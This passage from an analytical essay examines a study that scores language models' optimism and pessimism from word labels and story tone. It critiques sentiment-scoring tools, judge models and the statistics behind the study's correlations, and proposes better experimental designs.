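| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The non-experts and the language models gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words, while the experts favoured stories that differed in meaning from the rest. The experts were two people with some training, so their judgement of creativity may not be definitive, but they agreed well with each other, and the automatic measures mostly support their ratings.

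None of the measures covers emotion. The only evidence on it comes from the non-experts' explanations of how they told human and AI stories apart. They described human stories as "emotional" and "relatable" and AI stories as having "no feeling". These comments are about emotional depth, which doesn't show whether a story is cheerful or sad. The researchers could still use their collection to study mood. People and models wrote from a word set containing "gloom" under identical instructions, so scoring those stories for sadness would be a simple next step.

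### Adding more requirements

Requiring five words constrains a story only lightly. In *CS4*, Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues used many more constraints to measure models' creativity. They started from 100 story ideas, such as a couple struggling to keep their relationship intact as they age, and had GPT-4 write 39 constraints for each. Each idea became five prompts, with 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints. A model asked for any story about a dragon can more or less retell one from its training data, but few existing stories will meet 39 specific requirements.

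GPT-4 first wrote a "base" story from the idea alone, and each tested model then revised it to fit the constraints. This makes the results easier to compare for quality, but it would spoil a test of tone, because the base story's tone comes from GPT-4.

Six small models wrote 500 stories each. As the number of constraints rose from 7 to 39, the share of constraints that the stories satisfied fell by about 35 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 and by about 20 per cent for Google's Gemma. The models also declined in different ways. Between 7 and 23 constraints, Llama 2's stories stayed about as coherent as before, but the share of constraints they satisfied fell by 25 per cent. These are old models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and current ones would surely do better. But when a model can't meet every constraint, what it drops could well affect the story's mood.

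*CS4* compares versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. With 7 constraints, the version with preference training wrote much better stories than the one without it, but the gap nearly closed at 31 and 39. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that preference training helps a model choose among good stories it has already learned, and that this helps less when few of them fit the constraints. If training also gives models a habitual tone, that tone may be easier to find with loose prompts, because many stories fit them.

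In early trials, ChatGPT tended to get around having many constraints by writing a fantasy story, where almost anything can happen, so the researchers used only ideas for realistic fiction in half of the benchmark. The CSI prompt leaves the genre open, so GPT-4o was free to write a ghost story, which tends to be gloomy. A study could ask for realistic fiction throughout, but it would then not show which genres a model prefers.

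### When the prompt names the tone

Atmakuru and colleagues examined which of the 39 constraints the OLMo models satisfied. Constraints on style, tone, and specific actions and events were among the easiest. The models failed more often on constraints involving obscure knowledge or interactions between characters. So a model will usually adopt a tone if the prompt asks for one, and several well-known story tasks ask for one.

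Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories simple enough for a three-year-old, as training material for very small models. To vary the stories, each prompt specified a verb, a noun and an adjective to include, drawn at random from a basic vocabulary. Many prompts also called for features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. Because bad endings in the collection were often specified in the prompt, counting them would be a poor way to measure how pessimistic GPT-4 was.

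Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT is Devastated and LLaMA is Content*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 for single sentences. They gave the models three keywords and one of 18 emotions, and told them to add only connecting words. They stated the emotion as an English word, as an emoji, or as levels of valence, arousal (energy) and dominance (control), in words or numbers. For the keywords finals, semester and math, with the emotion "anxious", the English word produced a sentence about feeling nervous, but the emoji meant to convey the same emotion produced "I'm so happy I passed my math finals this semester!"

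The keywords were the same both times, so the mood depended on how the model interpreted the requested emotion. In a survey, people saw an emotion written as a word and chose the best match from four sentences, each generated from a different way of stating that emotion. With GPT-4's sentences, they chose the one generated from the word 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

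Longer stories can also have a set tone. Mazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4* requires ten elements in every story: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone, such as "earnest whimsy", "graceless beauty" or "thistle-blown hope". Seven language models grade each story on 18 questions, including how well it achieves the requested tone. In that version, GPT-5.2 had the highest mean score, 8.5 out of 10, and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, 5.8. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, an earlier version required the same ten elements in shorter stories. The benchmark now compares pairs of stories instead of scoring each one out of 10.

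In this benchmark, a high score for tone means that the model followed its instructions. For example, two models given only five neutral words might write stories that average 3 and 6 out of 10 for tragedy. When told to write a sad story, both might score 8. The models still differ in what they write without a requested tone, but the instruction hides that difference, and it hides more of it when the models are better at following instructions.

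A model's sentiment tendency might still show when the prompt specifies the mood. Researchers could ask for a happy story and a sad one from the same words and see which request the model fulfils less well. But a poor result could reflect a lack of skill just as easily as a tendency against that mood. When GPT-4 wrote sentences from emotion words, those for "excited" and "proud" conveyed the emotion least well. This does little to show that GPT-4 tends towards negative sentiment, and Choudhury and colleagues conclude only that models can struggle with certain positive emotions.

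In Mazur's benchmark, one of the ten categories in a prompt may be "None", and sometimes that category is tone. One of the three highest-rated stories, by GPT-5, came from such a prompt. Scoring only these stories for mood would come closer to measuring the models' own tendencies, but the other nine elements still influence the result. A motivation such as "to transmute pain into a masterpiece" largely determines the emotional course of a story. Language models also picked each set of elements from random options, and other models rated how well the elements fitted together, so the prompts reflect models' preferences too.

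| Task | What the prompt requires | Tone in the prompt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI story task | 5 words | Not mentioned | No limit |
| Three-cue-word task | 3 words and no obvious plot | Not mentioned | Up to 5 sentences |
| CS4 | 7 to 39 constraints | Named in some constraints | About 500 words |
| Required-elements benchmark | 10 story elements | Usually named | 600 to 800 words |
| TinyStories | 3 words, often with other features | Sometimes a bad ending | A few paragraphs |
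| Keyword sentences | 3 words | Always an emotion | One sentence |

The CSI prompt does well not to mention a mood, but its word lists may still hint at one. A person who asks for a story with "tears", "warning" and "spirits" probably wants something dark, and a model trained to be helpful may guess this. If so, five tragic words are partly an instruction to write a dark story, and the model's own tendency should be easiest to see with mixed lists, where the hints conflict.

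### Length, temperature and repetition

Longer stories have more room to change mood. GPT-4o's ghost story has spirits weeping over lost lives, but its heroine ends up as a revered figure who bridges the worlds of the living and the dead. If the story had been limited to one or two sentences, it might have included only the weeping. Without a limit, models can also write different amounts, which could explain part of any difference in tone. Setting a limit doesn't fully solve this, because models don't always follow it. When Atmakuru and colleagues asked for about 500 words, the typical story from the preference-trained OLMo ran to 843. Mazur gives models a range of 600 to 800 words, counts the words before grading and checks whether length is related to the scores.

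Ma and colleagues give no separate temperature for the stories, so their default of 0 seems to apply. *CS4* used 0.8. At 0, a model writes essentially one story per list. If it would write a sad ending 40 per cent of the time at an ordinary temperature, that single story may well not show this.

There is also a choice between using many lists and getting several stories from each. Suppose that average story scores differ between lists with a standard deviation of *B*, and that stories from the same list differ with a standard deviation of *W*. With *L* lists and *k* stories per list, the standard error of the overall average is

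√(*B*²/*L* + *W*²/(*L* × *k*))

If *B* is 1.5 points and *W* is 1 point, 100 lists with one story each give a standard error of 0.18. Twenty lists with five stories each also make 100 stories, but the standard error is 0.35. Ma and colleagues' choice of many lists with one story each is therefore a good way to estimate an average. However, this design can't separate *B* from *W*. If one list leads to a cheerful story and another to a sad one, the difference could come from the words or from random variation between stories written from the same list. Separating the two requires several stories per list, generated at a temperature above 0 so that they can differ.

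### Checking that the words were used

A seed word can't serve its purpose if the model leaves it out of the story. In *CS4*, GPT-3.5 judges whether a story meets each constraint, and Mazur's graders mark each of the ten elements separately. Ma and colleagues report no such check, although a simple text search would find most omissions. Recent models rarely omit any of five words, so omissions probably have little effect.

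Deciding what counts as using a word is harder. The published extracts from GPT-4o's two stories have "exception" where the prompt asked for "exceptions", and "warnings" where it asked for "warning". Most readers would accept both, but in the CSI, forms of the same word can have opposite labels, as "using" and "used" do for GPT-4o. A story that swaps one for the other no longer has the mix of words that the researchers assigned to it. A simple word search would also count "nobody shed any tears" as a use of "tears".

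## How a story is given a sentiment score

A program that scores the mood of a story has to handle negated phrases like "nobody shed any tears". The simplest programs add up values for individual words. Trained classifiers learn from labelled sentences. The newest method, which Ma and colleagues use for the CSI, is to have a language model read the whole story and rate it. These methods can give very different scores to the same story, especially one that is sad in the middle and ends well.

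### Adding up the words

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words with a sentiment value for each. VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014 for scoring social media posts, combines a lexicon with rules about grammar and punctuation. Each value in its lexicon is the average of several people's ratings. For example, the page *vader sentiment* shows that nine people rated "hateful" between −1 and −3 and a tenth rated it +1, for an average of −2.2.

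Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the rules that adjust these values. The main ones are:

- An intensifier such as "very" moves the value of a following word 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is a little weaker if another word stands in between.
- A negation among the three words before multiplies the value by −0.74. The list of negations includes "not", "never" and "without", and also "despite".
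- Capital letters move a word's value 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
- If the text contains "but", everything before it counts half and everything after it counts one and a half times.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

If the adjusted values add up to *S*, the final result is

compound score = *S* / √(*S*² + 15)

which always lies between −1 and 1.

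In the invented sentence "The villagers were not very hateful", VADER gives "hateful" a value of −2.2. "Very" changes this to −2.493, and "not" multiplies that by −0.74, which gives 1.845. No other word has a value, so the compound score is 1.845/√(3.40 + 15), or 0.43. Without "very" it would be 0.39, so VADER wrongly rates "not very hateful" as more pleasant than "not hateful".

Long texts can also get similar compound scores even when their word values have very different totals. If the values in a story add up to 12, its compound score is 0.95. Doubling the total to 24 raises the score only to 0.99. People therefore usually score long texts one sentence at a time, an approach that vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* suggests even for novels.

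Fiction is also hard to score with a lexicon because much of the feeling is implicit. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, point out that literary writing tends to evoke emotion through concrete objects and situations and relies less on emotional words. For example, "She laid two places, then put one plate back" is sad but contains no word that a lexicon would score as sad.

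### Learning from labelled sentences

A classifier can, in principle, learn that the plate matters. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one for fiction to compare human-written and model-written continuations of stories. They started from a classifier trained on Reddit comments, which has 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). Reddit comments aren't much like novels, so they had GPT-5.5 choose the three best labels for each of 12,000 sentences of literary prose, then trained the classifier further on 10,000 of those sentences.

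The classifier scores every label for each sentence, and the researchers keep the label with the highest score. They then group the labels into families, such as "conflict" (anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust) and "sadness/loss" (sadness, grief, disappointment and remorse). The output for a story is the share of its sentences in each family. These shares don't give a single sentiment score, because surprise and curiosity are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A researcher who wanted one could subtract the share of sad sentences from the share of warm ones, but that would ignore the other families.

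Li and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 sentences they had kept out of the training. Its label matched GPT-5.5's first choice 53 per cent of the time. Labelling every sentence "neutral" would have produced a match 35 per cent of the time. With only four broad groups (surprise and curiosity, conflict, neutral, and everything else), agreement rose to 66 per cent.

Those figures compare one model with another. In a separate check, three people sorted 1,000 sentences into families, and their answers agreed with GPT-5.5's with a kappa of 0.68. Kappa corrects for chance in the same way as the CSI's corrected consistency rates, and 0.68 is decent for emotions in fiction. But this kappa measures human agreement with the labels the classifier learned from. The classifier reproduces those labels imperfectly, so its own agreement with people is probably lower.

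The classifier was least accurate on the rarer emotions. It found none of the four sentences that GPT-5.5 had labelled "grief" and only 4 of the 32 labelled "nervousness". When it labelled a sentence "optimism", it was right one time in five. It did better on sadness, finding 72 per cent of the sad sentences. Li and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on families of emotions and make no claims about single emotions.

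They also simulated how the classifier's errors affect a comparison between two sets of stories. If the sets really differed by about 20 percentage points in their share of emotionally charged sentences, the classifier would show a difference of about 10. They conclude that its errors can hide a difference but can't create one. This holds only if the classifier makes the same kinds of error on both sets. If one writer names feelings openly and the other implies them, the classifier may well miss more of the second writer's emotion, and a difference could appear where there is none.

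### Asking another model

A judge model takes in the whole story at once, so it can in principle allow for irony, or for a sad scene that leads to a happy ending. In the CSI, the judge is Qwen2-72B. It receives the story with a short rubric and returns two whole numbers from 1 to 10, one for tragedy and one for comedy. The rubric describes three points on each scale:

| Score | Tragedy | Comedy |
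|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost no tragic elements | Almost no comic elements |
| 5 | A moderately tragic plot with some emotional setbacks | Some comic plot, fairly light-hearted |
| 10 | Profound tragedy with a strong emotional impact | A very happy ending, strongly comic and delightful |

Separate scales are a good idea, since a story can be both sad and funny, but each scale combines qualities that don't always occur together. To score 10 for comedy, a story needs an "extremely happy ending with strong comedic aspects", so humour and a happy ending count towards the same number. A farce in which everybody is ruined has only the humour, and a tender story about a family reunion has only the happy ending. The rubric doesn't explain how to score either, and a 5 could mean a mildly funny story or a serious one that ends well. The Chinese version has the same problem.

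The tragedy scale doesn't mention the ending. Its middle point requires only a moderately tragic plot and some setbacks, which would cover many stories, because most plots need something to go wrong. The top of the scale also depends on quality. A clumsy story in which six people die may not be "profound" or have much impact, so a better writer could score higher for tragedy without writing gloomier stories.

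"Emotional impact" could refer to the characters' emotions or the reader's. Mori, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Storytelling and Emotions*, repeat a screenwriting teacher's advice to distinguish the characters' emotions from the audience's. In a comedy, for example, the characters may be under great stress while the audience laughs at them. The rubric mentions both setbacks, which happen to characters, and delight, which is presumably the reader's.

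Ma and colleagues plot only how negative the stories are, apparently using the tragedy score, so the confusion in the comedy scale should have little effect on their main result. The choice of Qwen2-72B as judge is more worrying, because it was one of the six models under test and rated its own 600 stories as well as the other models'. In the association test it put "government" under tragedy. If it also rates stories about governments as sadder than a reader would, its ratings partly repeat its own word associations. This could affect any model's stories, but it would make the test look too successful most of all for Qwen2, whose seed words came from those same associations.

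Human ratings of even a small sample would help settle how serious this is, but Ma and colleagues report no human ratings and no second judge model.

### From sentence scores to an emotional arc

When each sentence has its own score, a researcher can plot the scores in sequence and see how the story's mood changes. The curve is called an emotional arc. Mori and colleagues trace the idea to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who drew such curves by hand, including "Man in Hole", in which somebody gets into trouble and gets out of it. In 2016, Reagan and colleagues computed arcs for stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and sorted them into six basic shapes.

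Raw sentence scores jump about too much to show a shape, so researchers smooth them. A simple way is to replace each score with the average of itself and its neighbours. If *s*ⱼ is the score of sentence *j*, the smoothed score at sentence *t* is

*a*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋ₕ + … + *s*ₜ + … + *s*ₜ₊ₕ) / (2*h* + 1)

where *h* is the number of neighbours on each side. A larger *h* gives a smoother curve but blurs short passages. This is a real drawback for short stories, where the happy ending may be only a sentence or two long.

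Some classifiers make the blurring worse. Many only label text as positive, neutral or negative. The usual way to get a finer score is to use the classifier's confidence, so that "positive" with a confidence of 0.67 becomes +0.67 and "neutral" becomes 0. Lyngbaek and colleagues found that these scores still bunch up at zero and the two extremes. Smoothing then pulls them towards the middle, and the arc loses much of its detail.

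An arc also shows the order of a story's scores, which a single average leaves out. Suppose the eight parts of a story score −0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −0.5, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The average is −0.1, so the story counts as slightly sad, even though its last two parts average 0.55. A second story with the same scores in reverse order has the same average, but it starts happily and its last two parts average −0.25.

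Neither the average score nor the ending score is the correct one. The average is a fair summary of how gloomy a story is overall, but the ending seems closer to what psychologists call optimism, an expectation that things will turn out well. A model could write very sad stories that nearly always end in rescue, and it would be odd to call those stories pessimistic because of their low averages. A classifier can also target optimism more directly. Tabusca and Dinu (2025), in *Optimism, Pessimism, and the Language between*, trained one to tell optimistic from pessimistic social media posts, though it would need new tests before being used on fiction.

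### One ghost story, three methods

GPT-4o's ghost story is a good test case because its heroine, Cassandra, ends up better off. Ma and colleagues print four extracts, covering her grandmother's legends, her walk into the dark, her meeting with a spirit, and her later life as a wise and revered figure in her village.

The table below applies VADER's rules to the extracts, but with word values invented for illustration. Every plainly unpleasant word gets −2 and every plainly pleasant one gets 2.

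| Extract | Unpleasant words | Pleasant words | Sum | Compound score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legends | weeping, cried, tears, sorrow, lost | entranced | −8 | −0.90 |
| Into the dark | warnings, dark | safety | 1.48 | 0.36 |
| The spirit speaks | confusion, broken, tears, sorrow | none | −8 | −0.90 |
| Cassandra's later life | none | revered, wisdom, empathy | 6 | 0.84 |

The second row is clearly wrong, because it gives a mildly positive score to the most ominous moment of the story. The extract begins "Despite the warnings", and VADER treats "despite" as a negation, so the −2 for "warnings" becomes 1.48. VADER also counts "safety" as pleasant, even though Cassandra is leaving the safety of the village behind.

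Even so, the overall arc is about right, starting low and finishing high. The average score is −0.15 and the ending scores 0.84, so a researcher would classify the story as slightly sad using the average but happy using the ending.

The fiction classifier would give each extract one label. Sensible labels would probably be sadness for the first and third, fear for the second and admiration for the last. In testing, the classifier correctly labelled 72 per cent of sad sentences but only half of the fearful ones and 4 of the 12 admiring ones. It is therefore most likely to mislabel the happy ending, and its result would probably be gloomier than a careful reader's.

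Qwen2-72B gave the whole story 6 for tragedy and 2 for comedy. The tragedy score fits the story's many tears and lost lives. The comedy score is harder to explain. Nothing in the extracts is funny, which would justify a low score, but the happy ending should raise it. The judge seems to have given the ending little weight.

The festival story scored 8 for comedy, though its extracts don't contain any jokes either. Both stories end with a village honouring the main character, Kofi for his drumming and Cassandra for her wisdom. Going by the extracts, neither humour nor the ending alone can explain the gap between 8 and 2. The most likely explanation is the overall mood, which the comedy scale isn't supposed to measure on its own. Both pairs of scores are reasonable as judgements of mood, but they don't follow the rubric very closely.

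### How well the scores match readers

Readers disagree about mood, which limits how well any tool can score it. Lyngbaek and colleagues tested several tools on 6,300 sentences from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Sylvia Plath's poems and Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. At least two people had rated each sentence. The figures below are rank correlations, which work like *r* but use only the order of the scores.

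| Method | All four genres | Hemingway |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Syuzhet, a lexicon made for literature | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Multilingual classifier for Twitter posts | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Their own method | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| One reader with another | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The researchers' own method converts sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the direction from typical negative sentences to typical positive ones. A new sentence's score is its position along that direction. The method seems to do as well as the human readers, but it has two advantages. Its example sentences came from the same four collections as the test sentences, though none were in the test itself. Each tool is also compared with the readers' average, which is steadier than any one reader's ratings, so a tool can reach 0.66 without being better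 than a person at judging sentiment.

VADER does no better than Syuzhet, which ignores negations and intensifiers. *Can Sentiment Analysis Reveal Structure in a Plotless Novel?* (2019) had already compared the two on Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* and found almost identical distributions of sentence scores. That alone proved little, because two tools can give high scores to the same number of sentences but not to the same sentences. The newer correlations are better evidence that VADER's grammar rules don't help much with fiction. Sentences like the one about the plate are probably the larger difficulty.

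Suslov and Hashimoto (2026) ran the most direct test of a judge model in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*. They had Google's Gemma 4 31B rate the 1,923 Hemingway sentences from 1 to 10 and compared its ratings with the average of two readers' ratings. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.60. Tau is the share of sentence pairs that both sets of ratings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so Gemma ordered roughly 80 per cent of pairs the same way as the readers.

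Tau is usually lower than the rank correlations in the table, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. However, both studies tested a multilingual Twitter classifier, apparently the same one. In the earlier study, it scored 0.57 on Hemingway, compared with 0.43 for VADER. In the later study, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.60 for Gemma. Gemma, the judge model, is therefore very likely much better than VADER.

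A model can rank sentences in the right order and still give them inaccurate scores. Gemma's ratings were off by 0.82 points on average. A program that gave every sentence a 5 would have been off by only 0.60, because 84 per cent of the readers' scores lay between 4 and 6. But that program could not find the emotional parts of a book. On the 305 sentences that readers found clearly positive or negative, it was off by 1.96 points, compared with 1.12 for Gemma.

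Suslov and Hashimoto noticed that Gemma consistently rated sentences about death, violence and crime too negatively, even where the context was positive. Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, found a similar negative bias in GPT-4o's ratings of about 150,000 sentences and phrases from film reviews. GPT-4o agreed with people on 83 per cent of the negative ones but only 64 per cent of the positive ones. GPT-4o and people gave opposite ratings in 2,735 cases, and in 2,505 of these, people rated the text positive and GPT-4o rated it negative.

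Some of these reviews praise films about grim subjects. People read "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" as a compliment, but GPT-4o classified it as negative. Messerschmidt and colleagues suggest that agreement is lower on positive texts in large part because they are shorter and give less context. Length doesn't obviously explain the disagreement over films about grim subjects, though. If Qwen2-72B also treats a grim subject as negative sentiment, a ghost story will score high for tragedy partly because it has dead people in it, even if the ghosts are kind.

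Such errors vary from tool to tool, so the choice of tool matters. *Sentiment Analysis of German Sign Language Fairy Tales* (2026) reports that a well-regarded program for German labelled more than 90 per cent of the passages neutral. The researchers then switched to a majority vote among four language models. A vote can correct an error made by one model, but not one that all four share.

All this evidence concerns sentences or short passages, whereas the CSI judge rates whole stories. The nearest evidence on whole stories is about quality. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) asked judge models which of two Reddit stories was better. The best model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story with more reader votes 73 per cent of the time. Small open models did so 56 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Tone is surely easier to judge than quality,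 so models would probably do better on it. Still, the gap between models suggests that one judge can't replace another without a check.

### What a proper check would involve

The first step is to have people read a sample of the stories, including some by every model under test and some by human writers. At least three readers should rate each story without knowing who wrote it or what the seed words were. The readers and the judge model should answer the same separate questions about how sad the story is, how funny it is and how well it ends. The readers' agreement with each other then shows how much agreement it's fair to expect from the judge.

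A high correlation with readers isn't enough, because the judge could still be unfair to one model. For each model that wrote stories, researchers should work out

bias = average of (judge's score − readers' average score)

Comparisons between models still hold if the judge rates every model's stories one point too tragic, but if it does so only for Llama's, Llama will look gloomier than it is. Comparing the judge's scores with readers' scores for each model can reveal such differences, including whether Qwen2-72B scores its own stories differently. Suppose the gap between judge and readers varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 100 stories per model, the standard error is 0.15 for each model's bias and about 0.21 for the difference between two models' biases, so a difference of half a point would usually be detectable.

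Editing a story can show what the judge is responding to. Researchers could rewrite only the last paragraph of Cassandra's story so that the forest keeps her. The score for the ending should drop sharply. They could also keep every event but replace "weeping", "sorrow" and "tears" with plainer words. If the tragedy score falls from 6 to 3, it depended heavily on vocabulary, which the seed words control.

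Repeating the ratings with two or three other judge models, none of them under test, would cost very little. Collecting human ratings would take more work but is feasible. Six models with 100 stories each and three readers per story would require 1,800 ratings, or about 90 hours of reading at three minutes a story.

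## What the link between word lists and story tone proves

Ma and colleagues found that each of the six models wrote more negative stories when the prompt contained more words that the model had put under tragedy, with correlations above 0.85. From this they conclude that the CSI measures something intrinsic to each model and predicts its behavior outside the test.

The abstract describes the figure as a correlation between "CSI scores" and what the models write, which is easy to misread. The story prompts don't depend on a model's optimism, pessimism or neutrality score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama had very different pessimism scores, yet both wrote from the same six mixes of comic and tragic words. So the correlation is between the labels on words and the tone of the stories, within one model at a time. Testing whether a model with a high pessimism score writes darker stories would require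 comparing models, with only six data points per language.

Ma and colleagues report that differences in tone between a model's Chinese and English stories correspond to differences in its CSI scores. Their example is GPT-4o, whose scores and story tone were both nearly the same in the two languages. This is weak support, because two small differences would match even if they were unrelated. Llama would be a better example, since its pessimism score was much higher in Chinese. Even with Llama, though, the seed words, the story prompt and the judge's rubric all change with the language, and any of them could shift the story scores.

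### Single stories or averages

Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as a correlation between the proportions of seed words and the sentiment scores of the stories. They don't specify whether they used 600 pairs of numbers for each model, one per story, or first averaged the 100 stories from each mix and used only six pairs. The choice makes a large difference to the result.

Suppose that each extra tragic word adds *b* points to a story's tragedy score, and that stories from the same mix vary with a standard deviation of σ. If *s* is the standard deviation of the number of tragic words across the prompts, and each data point is an average of *m* stories, the correlation is about

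r = *b* × *s* / √(*b*² × *s*² + σ²/*m*)

With six equally common mixes, from no tragic words to five, *s* is 1.71. If each tragic word adds 0.5 points and stories vary by 2 points, *r* is 0.39 for single stories (*m* = 1) and 0.97 for averages of 100 stories. The stories are the same, but averaging removes nearly all the variation between them. When *r* is 0.39, the mix accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in tone between stories.

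The formula also gives the effect each tragic word must have under each reading of the 0.85 correlation. If the correlation uses averages, and stories from the same mix of words have a standard deviation of 2 points, each tragic word needs to add only 0.19 points. Replacing five comic words with five tragic ones would then make a story less than one point darker, which few readers would notice. If the correlation uses single stories, each tragic word must add almost a full standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 points, five words would add 9.4 points, but a scale from 1 to 10 spans only 9. The standard deviation would therefore have to be much smaller, perhaps 1 point, and the five words would add 4.7 points.

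GPT-4o's two published stories scored 1 and 6 for tragedy, a difference that looks more like the large effect. But Ma and colleagues chose the stories as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

The correlation of 0.85 is also much less precise if it comes from six averages rather than 600 stories. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be 0.12 to 0.98 for six averages, compared with roughly 0.83 to 0.87 for 600 stories. The upward trend is unlikely to be a fluke, because it appeared in every model, but six points are too few to tell whether the link is moderate or nearly perfect.

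Even a correlation across single stories would depend on how the researchers chose the lists. They used each mix equally often, so all-comic and all-tragic lists were each as common as any given ratio of comic to tragic words. If they had drawn words at random from those that GPT-4o had labelled firmly, about 36 per cent of the words would have been tragic and most lists would have been mixed. The standard deviation of the number of tragic words per list would have fallen from 1.71 to about 1.08, and the correlation in the example would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.26. Using extreme lists is a sensible way to detect an effect, but the correlation overstates how well the labels would predict the tone of stories from ordinary lists.

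### Same correlation, different tone

Suppose model A's stories average a tragedy score of 2 when the words are happy and 6 when they are sad, while model B's average 4 and 8. Sad words raise the average by 4 points for both models. If their stories also vary equally, both models have the same correlation between word list and tragedy score, even though B's stories average 2 points higher with either list.

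Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the correlations above 0.85 for Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo don't show which model writes darker stories. Most people would want to know that about a model's pessimism. The average story score at each mix of words would be more informative.

Comparing those averages wouldn't be fair either, because each model seems to have received lists built from its own labels. This probably favours the models with high pessimism scores. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama rank all English words in the same order, from 0 (most pleasant) to 100 (most unpleasant), and differ only in where they draw the lines between comic, neutral and tragic.

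| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words under tragedy | 13% | 31% |
| Average rank of a tragic word | 94 | 85 |
| Share of words under comedy | 73% | 45% |
| Average rank of a comic word | 37 | 22 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo puts only the darkest words under tragedy, while Llama also puts milder ones there. Llama is also stricter about comedy, so its comic words are more pleasant on average. As a result, its seed words are more pleasant than GPT-3.5 Turbo's in all six mixes. If the two models wrote the same way, Llama's stories would be lighter, despite its higher pessimism score.

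Real models don't rank words identically, but the same problem affects the comparison between languages. Llama's most frequent tragic words in Chinese include the words for "I", "use" and "information", so a list of five "tragic" Chinese words may be quite mild. If Llama's Chinese stories were no darker than its English ones, the mild words could be the reason.

### Words that are sad for almost everyone

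The word "tears" would make almost any writer's story sadder. If a human novelist wrote stories from GPT-4o's 600 word lists, the stories would very likely also become darker as the number of tragic words rose. Their tone would then correlate positively with GPT-4o's labels, but nobody would conclude from this that the labels had captured something intrinsic to the novelist.

GPT-4o's ghost story had "tears" and "warning" among its seed words. The other three, "adult", "beliefs" and "spirits", are less obviously sad, so they are better evidence about GPT-4o itself, but that evidence is mixed. "Broken beliefs" bind the ghosts to the forest, which fits the tragic label, while "adult" appears in the happiest part of the story, the account of Cassandra's later life. One story can't settle anything, but it shows how a list can produce a dark story even when some of its words don't make the story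 darker.

A correlation based on the number of tragic words can't show which of those words affected a story's tone. If only "tears" and "warning" affected it, the other three would still count as successful predictions.

### Splitting a story score into parts

These objections are easier to compare if each story score is a sum of five parts:

story score = overall mean + model effect + word effect + model-by-word effect + noise

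The overall mean is the average tone across all models and word lists. The model effect is how much darker or lighter one model's stories are than the average when every model uses the same words. The word effect is how much a list shifts the tone of all models' stories. The model-by-word effect is any extra shift that occurs only when a particular model uses a particular list. Noise covers everything else, including chance differences between stories that one model writes from the same list.

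For models A and B, the overall mean is 5. The model effect is −1 for A and +1 for B, and the word effect is −2 for the happy list and +2 for the sad list. B's stories from the sad list average 8, which equals 5 + 1 + 2, so there is no model-by-word effect. If they averaged only 6, switching from the happy list to the sad list would add 4 points to A's average but only 2 to B's, and that difference would be a model-by-word effect.

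Claims about models need different terms:

| Claim | Term it needs |
|---|---|
| Stories with more tragic words are darker | Word effect, model-by-word effect or both |
| Llama writes darker stories than GPT-3.5 Turbo | Model effect |
| GPT-4o's labels reveal something particular to GPT-4o | Model-by-word effect |
| Language models in general write cheerful stories | Overall mean, compared with human writers |

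Ma and colleagues' correlation supports the first claim. Within a single model, the overall mean and the model effect are the same for every story, so they can't contribute to the correlation. The word effect and the model-by-word effect can both contribute, and the published result doesn't separate them. Their conclusion about intrinsic characteristics of the models depends on the second or third claim.

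A large word effect and a small model-by-word effect seem most likely, because the models that Kriegmair and Wulff studied mostly agreed about which words are pleasant. But those models only rated words, and models may differ more when they build a plot around a word.

### Lists that could tell the effects apart

The simplest improvement is to give every model the same lists. The words then no longer differ between models, so each model's average score over the lists gives its model effect. Sharing lists also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points between list averages and 1 point between stories from the same list. With 600 stories per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.10 if they use different lists and 0.06 if they share them.

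Detecting the model-by-word effect requires words that two models label differently. "Information" is one of GPT-4o's most frequent tragic words and one of Qwen2's most frequent comic words, and "health" is the reverse. GPT-4o put "ensure" under comedy and "provide" under tragedy, while Llama did the opposite.

Researchers could build one set of lists from words like "information" and another from words like "health", then have GPT-4o and Qwen2 write from both. They would calculate

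difference = (GPT-4o on "information" lists − GPT-4o on "health" lists) − (Qwen2 on "information" lists − Qwen2 on "health" lists)

where each item is an average tragedy score. If GPT-4o writes darker stories in general, this raises both of its averages and cancels out. If "health" makes everyone's stories darker, this raises one average for each model and cancels out too. Only the model-by-word effect remains. A result clearly above zero would mean that each model's labels predict its own stories in a way that the other model's labels do not.

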